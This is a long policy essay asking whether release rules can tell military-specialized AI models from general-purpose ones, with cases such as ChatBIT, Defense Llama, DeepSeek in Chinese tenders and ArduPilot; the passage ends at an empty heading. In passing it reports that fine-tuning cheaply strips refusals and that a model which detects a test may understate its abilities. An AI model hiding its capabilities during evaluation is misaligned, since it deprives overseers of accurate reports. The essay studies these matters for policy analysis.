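# Can Release Policy Distinguish Military-Specialized AI from General-Purpose Models?

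## What would a release policy have to tell apart?

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its work well. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. A release policy is the set of rules a developer, funder or government uses to decide whether to publish a model, its training data or its code, share them with some people, or withhold them. One proposed policy would leave general-purpose models open to everyone and withhold models built for military use. Someone would then have to decide which kind each model is before publication.

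### Open, closed and staged release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes degrees of access to a model, from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next are models that people can use only through one application, such as a chatbot, and models that outside programs can call over the internet. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", though most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves.

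A developer can also move along this range through staged release, opening access to progressively larger groups and watching for problems. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). That left little time to learn what outside users would do with the model before publishing the weights, which is a different kind of step from expanding hosted access.

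Nobody can take back published weights (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it and post it elsewhere. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while one that has published weights can only offer a corrected version, which users may not adopt. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in refusals with very little computing power, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). After release, checks on who is using a model fall to the distribution platforms and the firms that build on it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

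By contrast, a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues emphasized this in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), arguing that a model too risky to publish now may become safe to publish once safety methods and society's defences have improved.

The developer usually decides whether to release a model, but a funder can decide earlier by attaching conditions to its money. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise to pay American laboratories for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, which would give the government a role in release decisions. A defence ministry can be both funder and customer, and can insist that a model tuned on its data stay secret. Export authorities can intervene regardless of who built the model.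 *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, which it could do because it had never published the weights.

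Governments have not settled how tightly to control open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models would exempt American open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

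### The proposal and its two errors

Under the proposed policy, developers could publish the weights of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and weren't built for one in particular. Developers or a government would withhold military-specialized models, whose makers chose the training data, tuning or design for a military task. The policy is attractive because it would keep only a small class of models secret. It has a precedent in export control, where the states of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep one list of military items and another of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses.

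Others draw the line elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues would tie openness to demonstrated safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Under either scheme, it doesn't matter whether a model was intended for military use. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, come closer to the proposal, though they start from the opposite worry, about commercial models flowing into military systems. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI, and personal data, from commercial models altogether.

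Sorting models into "general" and "military" can lead someone to publish a military capability labeled "general" (a mistaken release) or to withhold civil research labeled "military" (a mistaken withholding).

A mistaken release mostly harms the people the capability is later used against. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems that used personal information to find targets in Gaza, and argue that they contributed to a large civilian death toll. None of these is a general-purpose model and none came from an open release, so they are evidence of who suffers when targeting software errs, but not of how often publishing a model leads to such harm. A mistaken release may also harm the publisher's own country. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in 2024 that rival states could use published weights to speed up military AI development without buying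 the chips that US export controls deny them.

The publisher itself may face little liability. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts and legislators are generally reluctant to hold the maker of a product with many lawful uses responsible for what others do with it. Telephone makers, for example, are not held responsible for crimes that people plan over the phone.

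Researchers are the first to suffer when a release is withheld by mistake. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that civil and military uses are unusually close in AI, which tempts governments to over-regulate through publication blackouts and travel restrictions on scientists. They add that officials who do not know how much a technique matters to national security may restrict it as a precaution. Much of this is a forecast, though controls on AI chips already exist and the authors expect controls on software to follow.

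When a model is withheld, the people who would have used it lose out along with researchers. Bengio and colleagues mention groups who adapt open models to minority languages or medical note-taking, and regions too poor to train a large model. Armed forces lose something too, since capable open models could help the Pentagon buy AI competitively, run it securely and try unusual applications, according to *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024).

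The harm from a release decision falls largely on people who have no part in making it, and the people who make it have their own reasons to favor one classification. A company that gains users by publishing its model has a motive to classify it as general-purpose, while an official who would be blamed for a leaked weapon has a motive to classify it as military.

The size of either error also depends on what is already available. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Withholding a model protects little if a foreign laboratory has published an equivalent. But marginal risk is awkward to use as a rule, because many small increases can add up to a large one.

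### Five tests

Whoever applies the proposal needs some fact about the model to check. Five kinds are available.

A *design test* classifies a model by what its makers built it to do, judging from their choice of training data, their tuning and their documents. US arms-export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1999) included a test of this kind. One way for an item to qualify as a "defense article" was for someone to have "specifically designed, developed, configured, adapted, or modified" it for a military application. It did not qualify this way if its predominant applications were civil, or if something in civil use matched it in form, fit and function, so the drafters evidently thought intent was not enough on its own.

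An *end-use test* classifies a model by what people will do with it. Catch-all controls in export law work partly this way, requiring an export licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use. So does the general-purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans things by their purpose and is unrelated to general-purpose models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a variant for weapons, with enhanced oversight for military systems that cannot work without machine learning and use it to help make, or advise on, decisions to use lethal force. This variant suits a finished system in the field, but a file of weights has no such role until somebody builds it into a system.

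An *end-user test* depends on who will have the model. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was of this type because it applied to "any foreign person", whatever that person wanted the models for. A developer can likewise exclude armed forces through a model's licence terms.

A *capability test* measures what a model can do, regardless of intentions. The US arms-export rules, as copied on the website CustomsMobile in February 2026, include a test of this kind, under which an article can be controlled if it "provides a critical military or intelligence advantage". Developers also run capability tests before release. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical know-how relevant to biological weapons and found that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling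 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other open-weight models of the time did about as well, so the test also gave evidence of marginal risk. A complication peculiar to AI is that a model that detects a test may understate what it can do, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the field's open problems.

A *provenance test* classifies a model by who paid for it and what data went into it. Khlaaf and colleagues favour looking at data because, they argue, AI systems run on ordinary chips and software and are distinguished by what they have learned. They suggest restricting data that supports intelligence, surveillance, command and similar military functions, and note that US munitions rules may already cover some of it. But a model's provenance may not match what it was designed for. A defence ministry may fund basic research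 with no weapon in mind, and a private firm may build a targeting model with its own money and commercially bought images.

Some of these facts are easier to establish than others on the day of release. The developer, at least, has records of the model's funding, data and design. A laboratory can measure the model's capabilities, within limits. End use and end user have to be predicted, unless the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can see who is using it and what they ask for.

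### What regulation scholars have found

Lawyers and computer scientists have studied a related distinction, between AI that does one task and AI that does many. Wang and colleagues give the fullest account. The makers of a task-specific system collect inputs paired with correct answers for that task and train the system to reproduce the answers. A general-purpose model is first trained to fill in missing pieces of a large amount of text or images, a method called self-supervision. To do that well, it builds an internal representation of its material, which can then be used for tasks nobody trained it on. Wang and colleagues classify a system by this initial training, so a general-purpose model that somebody later fine-tunes for a single prediction task still counts as general-purpose.

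A model can be both general and military, which is a problem for the proposal. "General" describes how many things a model can do, while "military" describes what someone wants it to do. A language model tuned on military text can fit both descriptions, and the proposal doesn't specify which should take precedence.

Task-specific systems are also easier to evaluate, Wang and colleagues explain, because examiners know what to measure, can define the range of inputs the system will meet, and can repeat one another's results. A general-purpose model has no such fixed target, and its behaviour changes with later fine-tuning and prompting. They conclude that regulators should generally target uses and consequences. Rules based on technical markers tend to miss some dangerous systems and catch harmless ones. A threshold for computing power, for example, can miss a misinformation bot that needs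 little of it and catch a climate model. Such rules also encourage evasion. When European law regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also change a plant's genes and may carry comparable or greater risks.

The paper argues from law and past regulation and does not measure how any AI rule has performed. Its advice to regulate by use is also hard to apply to model releases. That approach works best when regulators can wait to see how a technology is used and then act, but they lose the chance to act once a model is published. Wang and colleagues do accept rules aimed at the technology itself where rules about use are impractical, where the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the costs. The paper does not settle whether military AI meets those conditions.

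### Five example systems

The tests are easier to compare on fixed cases, and five will do.

- (A) A general open-weight language model, which answers questions, translates and drafts text. Hedlin names Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, both Chinese, among the capable ones now available.
- (B) The same model after somebody has fine-tuned it on military text, such as doctrine manuals and field reports. ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot whose spread RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, discusses as a regional security problem, is a real counterpart.
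- (C) An image detector trained on labelled aerial pictures of military vehicles. It marks the vehicles in a new picture and does nothing else.
- (D) An open-source drone autopilot written for hobbyists, which keeps a small aircraft steady and flies it along a chosen route. Its authors publish ordinary program code, and it need not contain a trained model at all.
- (E) A general coding model that can find flaws in software and exploit them. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in such skills by only four to seven months, by a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that Hedlin cites.

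## Can a model itself be specialized for military use?

Two of the five example systems, the language model tuned on military text (B) and the vehicle detector (C), were deliberately given a military character. A military purpose can enter a system through pretraining data, fine-tuning, connections to documents and sensors, run-time instructions, or integration into a weapon. Only pretraining and fine-tuning change the weights, so an examiner with just the weights can learn nothing about the other three.

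### Where the purpose enters

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A developer who wanted a military model from the start would need a huge amount of military writing for this stage, and there isn't enough. For *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) collected more than 4,300 unclassified US Army publications. These came to about 80 million tokens, but training even a small language model from scratch takes trillions. Instead, they took a general model and trained it further.

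Military text in the pretraining data is also a poor sign of military purpose. Armies publish much of their doctrine on the open web, where the makers of general models collect their data. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on four-choice questions about defence. The base version, which had not been tuned, got 72% right.

Fine-tuning leaves clearer evidence, because an examiner who has the original model can compare the weights and see that they were changed. The differences don't show what the new training was about, so the examiner has to question the model to find out. For example, Ruiz and Sell's tuned model, TRACLM-v3, correctly listed the Army's eight principles of sustainment, the doctrine for keeping troops supplied, while a general chatbot tuned from the same base got the list wrong.

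Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and train small extra matrices that work alongside them, a method called LoRA. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes it as a crucial technique for Chinese military researchers. With LoRA, the military specialization is a small separate file that its owner can keep secret while the general model stays public.

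Connecting a model to documents doesn't change its weights. In retrieval, the usual method, a program searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Outsiders can easily mistake retrieval for training. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) describes the Army's VictorBot as a model trained on internal information from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Army Creates AI Chatbot to Support Frontline Decisions* describes the same system as a discussion forum combined with an algorithm that draws on more than 500 military data repositories and links its answers to soldiers' posts. That sounds more like retrieval. If so, the secrets are in the repositories, and the weights may be no different from those of an ordinary commercial model.

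Instructions given at run time don't change the model either. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by Haver (2025) for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that a Chinese state-owned weapons institute won a patent in May 2025 for a military language model that comes with a set of prompt templates. Each template gives the model a role, an instruction, context, input data and a description of the output wanted. One tells the model to act as a strategic analyst looking for hidden threats, and anyone could type the same text into a general-purpose model.

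The last approach is integration, which combines a general model with other components. Cheung reports that researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aircraft and defence conglomerate, used Meta's Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while smaller agents trained by trial and error made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, the combination raised the jamming agent's reward score by about 25 to 31%. Someone examining Llama 2 alone would find a general language model.

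### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is the best-known military model made by fine-tuning. Six Chinese researchers described it in June 2024 in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024). Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, and the others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They wanted a model for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, and thought existing language models made up too much to be trusted with it. They fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models, with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

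Accounts differ on which Llama the model was built on. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story, names Llama 2 13B, while OODA Loop's version of the story has "Llama 13B". SiliconANGLE (2024) dates the model to the first Llama release, in February 2023. Cheung writes that it was based on Llama 2, but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote "LLaMA-13B", the name of the first generation. The first Llama is therefore the more likely base, and it would have been more than a year old when their paper came out.

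The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on Llama 13B. ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by 2.39 points on BLEU and by 3.21, 2.26 and 1.59 points on three versions of ROUGE. These measures count the words and phrases that a model's answer shares with a reference answer. They don't measure factual accuracy, which the researchers had set out to improve. In two examples that Cheung cites from the paper, ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately while Vicuna got it wrong, and ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis of how two Chinese measures of weapon effectiveness relate to each other while Vicuna's was superficial.

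Some coverage compared ChatBIT with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, because ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90 per cent as capable" as GPT-4. Vicuna's developers claimed that figure for their model in general conversation, so it doesn't show how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4 on military questions or anything else.

Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or the computing power behind it, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They wrote that they would later explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Meta, whose licence terms prohibited military use, called its model's role irrelevant. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, said 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens ordinarily used in training, and questioned what they could have achieved.

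### How much training does it take?

Pineau's comparison can be worked out. Training a language model takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and about four on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 7.8 × 10^10 operations per token. Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, the figure for Llama 2, therefore takes about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. If we assume ChatBIT's records averaged 500 tokens each, they totaled 50 million tokens, and one pass over them took about 4 × 10^18 operations. Pretraining would then have taken about 40,000 times as many operations as fine-tuning. If the base model was the first Llama, which Cheung says had 1 trillion training tokens, the ratio is 20,000. Ten passes over the records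 would reduce the ratio to 4,000 for Llama 2 or 2,000 for the first Llama.

A processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second would finish one pass in about eleven hours. The US Army's training times were similar. Ruiz and Sell trained their second model on the 80-million-token corpus in four and a half hours, using eight graphics processors at the Naval Postgraduate School, and spent another three and a half hours training it to follow instructions.

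Some AI laws use total training compute to identify the most powerful models. Fine-tuning ChatBIT added less than a hundredth of one per cent to the compute used to train its base model, so a threshold on total compute would catch both models or neither. A threshold on fine-tuning compute alone would have to be extremely low to catch ChatBIT. Because compute does not depend on the subject of the training text, that threshold would also catch a hospital tuning a model on its own notes or a student tuning one on recipes.

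Training data is no great obstacle either, because a general model can write much of it. Ruiz and Sell used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, to turn Army manuals into about 500,000 questions and answers for TRACLM-v3. Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters report based on a review of more than 80 papers and patents (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Those companies had not released the weights of their leading models, which suggests that keeping weights private doesn't stop a general model from helping to make a military one.

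### What American forces have built

The closest American counterpart to ChatBIT is Defense Llama, which the data company Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and the company offers the model only inside controlled US government environments.

One motive for building Defense Llama was to reduce refusals. Dan Tadross, who led Scale AI's federal work, told DefenseScoop that general models, even on classified networks, would decline some prompts about war planning or suggest a diplomatic solution (*Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users*, 2024). In a demonstration, a commercial model refused to describe the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, while Defense Llama answered in several paragraphs. The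 team also trained Defense Llama to write in the style of intelligence reports.

Part of Defense Llama's specialization was in what it was permitted to say and how it said it. The commercial model may well have been trained on information about Iran's tactics, which newspapers have covered for years. Because refusals are easy to remove, a model can lack them without being military, or have them and still be harmful. There is little independent evidence of how good Defense Llama is. Scale AI defended an advertisement that involved blowing up a building by telling The Intercept (2024) that its marketing was not meant to represent the product's capabilities accurately.

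Besides TRACLM, the US Army has built CamoGPT, which draws on internal doctrine and training materials. The Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping it in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reported that thousands of people used it daily. By then the Army had turned it back into a research platform and was giving staff access to more than 23 commercial models through another system. The Air Force planned to retire its chatbot, NIPRGPT, after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial models to more than three million people, starting with Google's Gemini.

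American forces, then, have been moving toward general models for everyday staff work. This is consistent with *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), which examined building military applications on Microsoft's commercial cloud and concluded that many of them can directly use a language model's ordinary ability to summarize and write text.

### Does specialization help?

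Tests so far suggest that fine-tuning helps a small model answer military questions, but that a more capable general model can do as well or better. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model got right.

| Test | Tuned model | Comparable general model | Newer or larger general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 577 questions from Army officer courses (Ruiz and Sell) | TRACLM-v3: 69.9 | Mistral 7B Instruct: 60.8 | Mixtral: 70.3; Llama 3 8B: 72.9 |
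| 973 questions on US doctrine and defence news (Park and colleagues) | Salute-LLM: 86.0 | Qwen3-8B: 77.3 | Qwen3-30B: 78.1; GPT-5: 92.2 |

TRACLM-v3 beat Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from the same family, by nine points. Llama 3 8B, a later model of about the same size, beat both without any Army training. But TRACLM-v3 led on some of Ruiz and Sell's other tests. It scored 85.6 to Llama 3's 59.5 at deciding whether one sentence in a military text follows another.

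Park and colleagues ran a fuller experiment, funded almost entirely by Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company. They collected 8,119 public US military and government documents and filtered them down to 107 million tokens. Training the base model on this text raised its score from 72.0 to 78.5. Training it next on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from doctrine and news, mixed with a larger set of general examples, raised the score to 85.1, and a last stage using pairs of better and worse answers brought it to 86.0. Because training texts of this size produced a fourteen-point gain, the small size of ChatBIT's dataset is weak evidence that its tuning achieved nothing.

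The test may favour Salute-LLM, the tuned model, because the same automatic process generated the test and training questions, though from different passages. Even so, GPT-5, which was not tuned for defence, scored higher. A policy that identified military models by their military knowledge would classify GPT-5 as more military than Salute-LLM.

In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues at the company EdgeRunner AI reported a better result for the specialized model. They tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and compared it with GPT-5 on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. Of the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner's model won three, GPT-5 won two and seven were ties. The ties are weak evidence that the models perform equally well. On one test, which had only 142 questions,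 EdgeRunner's error rate at low effort was far above GPT-5's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The company also keeps its test questions secret, citing national security, and offers audits only to US military members and civil servants.

Tuning did not make these models narrower. EdgeRunner's model did significantly worse than its base in only one of eighteen comparisons on general tests such as school mathematics and science. Salute-LLM averaged 64.7 on general tests, against 63.5 for Qwen3-8B. So a model like example B can be military and still be as general as example A. Park and colleagues plan to share their own model for research only, with people who apply for access, under terms that list prohibited uses.

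Answering questions about doctrine is also very different from making military decisions. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 historical scenarios, including whether they followed the laws of war. The best closed models mostly did, while small models meant for devices in the field broke those laws in nearly 70% of cases. Compressing the models to fit such devices made them much worse, and having them reason explicitly before answering made them safer. These differences reflect general ability and engineering, and a model's military training data would not reveal them.

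Armies have nevertheless invested in specialization. Haver concludes that the Chinese army and defence industry are likely prioritizing models fine-tuned for intelligence work, probably because they have seen the limits of general ones. The weapons institute's patent describes how this might work. Engineers would start with ChatGLM, a general open model, and build nine datasets from open sources, human informants, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical data on weapons. Specialists would check the fine-tuning material, and the model would retrieve current intelligence from a separate store as it ran. The design combines fine-tuning, retrieval and prompt templates, but only the fine-tuning would be visible in the weights.

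There is less evidence that such tools are in use. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military procurement records, but only three likely cases of buying or seeking it for intelligence, plus fifteen plausible ones. One of the three was a system to detect early signs of infectious disease. Haver doesn't assess the technical claims and warns that the developers and sellers have reason to exaggerate. Haver also reports that the army adopted DeepSeek's general models very quickly in early 2025, with more than 150 mentions in procurement documents by late May, though some documents account for several mentions. The Chinese army seems to want both general and specialized models.

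*A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, a Chinese paper, measures how much instruction tuning and retrieval each help a language model identify items such as weapons, places and organizations in military text. The score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of actual items it finds. The complete system scored 83.2, compared with 73.5 without instruction tuning and 68.5 without retrieval, so in this task the documents outside the model contributed more than the changes to its weights. This is one task and one system, but it is a reason not to assume that most of a system's military value is in its weights.

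### Detectors and their labels

Image detectors like example C are easier to classify because, unlike language models, they have a list of the kinds of object they distinguish. People train a detector on pictures in which they have drawn a box around each object and labeled it. Someone who opens the detector's file can usually see how many kinds there are, often with their names, and can run pictures through it to check. If the categories are models of tank and missile launcher, the military purpose is hard to deny.

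A dataset's contents are often better evidence of military specialization than its source. In the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force collected radar images of ground vehicles in a dataset called MSTAR and released part of it to the public. Its widely used version has ten categories, including the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 troop carrier and a bulldozer. Researchers around the world have trained classifiers on it, most of them probably to compare methods, and a test based on labels would class all of those classifiers as military. xView, which two US defence agencies published in 2018, also came from a military source, but unlike MSTAR it is not military by design. Its roughly one million labelled objects in satellite images fall into 60 mostly civil categories, such as buses, cranes and damaged buildings.

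Labels can mislead in other ways. ImageNet, a standard image dataset for civil computer vision, includes "tank", "warplane" and "aircraft carrier" among its 1,000 usual categories. A truck detector can serve a road planner or an artillery unit. A developer can also publish a civil vehicle detector and leave others to add military categories, which takes far fewer images than training from scratch. The distinction between civil and military models is even less clear for detectors that accept typed object names, because the user chooses the category at run time and can type "tank" as easily as "tractor". As image models become more general, example C becomes more like example B.

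### Filtering before release

If tuning can adapt a general model to military use this easily, a developer might try to make it harder by removing military text from the pretraining data. Researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026 by removing text on other subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text relevant to biological weapons. To filter the data, they flagged documents using a list of key terms, then ran a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, on the flagged documents. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300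 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But the filtered models could use the information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering out individual tokens removed as much medical ability as the earlier method of filtering out whole documents, with less loss of other knowledge. Across a hundredfold range of model sizes, filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, matching an unfiltered model on medical text would have taken about 7,000 times as much computing.

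Salute-LLM's 107 million tokens and ChatBIT's estimated 50 million are both below the 300 million tokens of tuning that the filtered biology models resisted. If filtering worked as well for military knowledge, it would make tuning on that scale much less effective. But neither experiment filtered military text, and there is reason to expect a worse result. The biology experiment removed a narrow technical literature that few civilian users need. Military writing covers supply, first aid, vehicle repair, map reading, computer security, law and history, which are also common subjects in civilian text. EdgeRunner's tests include battlefield medicine and computer security. A filter strict enough to remove what a combat medic needs would also remove much of what a paramedic needs.

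Filtering the training data would also do little against retrieval, since an army could keep its manuals in a document store and give the filtered model the relevant passages with each question. Filtering looks more promising for narrow subjects with their own literature, such as the design of particular weapons. A developer who filtered out such a subject could state what knowledge the published model lacked, and outsiders could test the claim by questioning the model.

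## Have developers managed to keep general models out of military use?

Few developers have tried to remove military knowledge from a general model. Developers who object to military use have mostly relied on rules in the licence terms of downloadable models or in the contracts for other models. Armed forces use general models widely anyway, including some whose developers had banned military use.

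### DeepSeek in Chinese tenders

The Chinese army advertises many of its purchases on a public website, and researchers search the notices for the names of AI models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its model weights. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025, and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

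Some Chinese military tenders involving DeepSeek are for work close to combat. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from three years. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another document asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". These buyers were asking contractors to build military tools around a general model, so DeepSeek itself did not have to make a military version.

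It is hard to tell from tenders how much the army uses these models. The website posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so even fifty DeepSeek notices would be about one in 90,000. But most of the others are presumably for ordinary supplies, and a unit that downloads free weights onto computers it already owns has no need to post a tender. Secret purchases would not appear on a public site either. Tenders can also overstate use, because they record what a unit asked for, which may never have arrived. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it came across had been built, and could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had collected. The notices are good evidence that Chinese units want general models for military work, though they don't reliably show how many units have them.

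Company and university claims need similar caution. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that claim.

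Cheung and Lau report that Chinese military researchers also have doubts. Some worry that the open parts of DeepSeek's software could expose code or let an enemy manipulate the system. Experts at an army artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too big for small autonomous vehicles and thought V3, which they described as more compact, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters, and this mistake is a reason not to rely heavily on this literature.

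### Commercial models at the Pentagon

American forces mostly buy access to general models from the companies that make them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses from logistics to "warfighting".

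The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The platform handles unclassified material, and the Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration. On May 1, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, to put advanced AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

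Google's classified contract gives the Pentagon even broader rights. It permits "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports summarized by Fudan University. The contract includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. If the two sides disagreed about what supervision was appropriate, Google could object, but the government would decide.

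Commercial models have also been used in combat operations. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's general model, through the software company Palantir in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said forces striking Iran used Palantir's Maven Smart System in a campaign involving 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven combines data and software from many sources, so the target count doesn't measure any language model's contribution.

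Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document in which the Pentagon requested a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that it had rejected this wording and that the final contract did not contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI rejected the wording, the request shows that the Pentagon, like the makers of Defense Llama, saw refusals as a problem.

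### ArduPilot over Russian airfields

A developer of ordinary software has even less control over how it is used than one who sells a hosted model. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists began writing in the late 2000s, matches example D. Farmers, surveyors and rescue teams use it.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian airfields with 117 small explosive-carrying drones, launched from trucks it had smuggled deep into Russia. The drones ran ArduPilot. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20, roughly half of them destroyed. Operators flew the drones remotely over Russian mobile phone networks, where signals arrive late and sometimes drop out. An autopilot helps by keeping the aircraft level between commands. The SBU also said that drones that lost their signal could use AI to continue along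 a planned route.

Chris Anderson, a co-founder of ArduPilot, said publicly that the software had started in his basement. The SBU did not need his permission or a special version to use it. The agency supplied the explosives, trucks, phone links and targets itself, so an examiner reading ArduPilot's code on the day of its release would have found a hobby autopilot and classified it as civil.

### Licence terms that forbid military use

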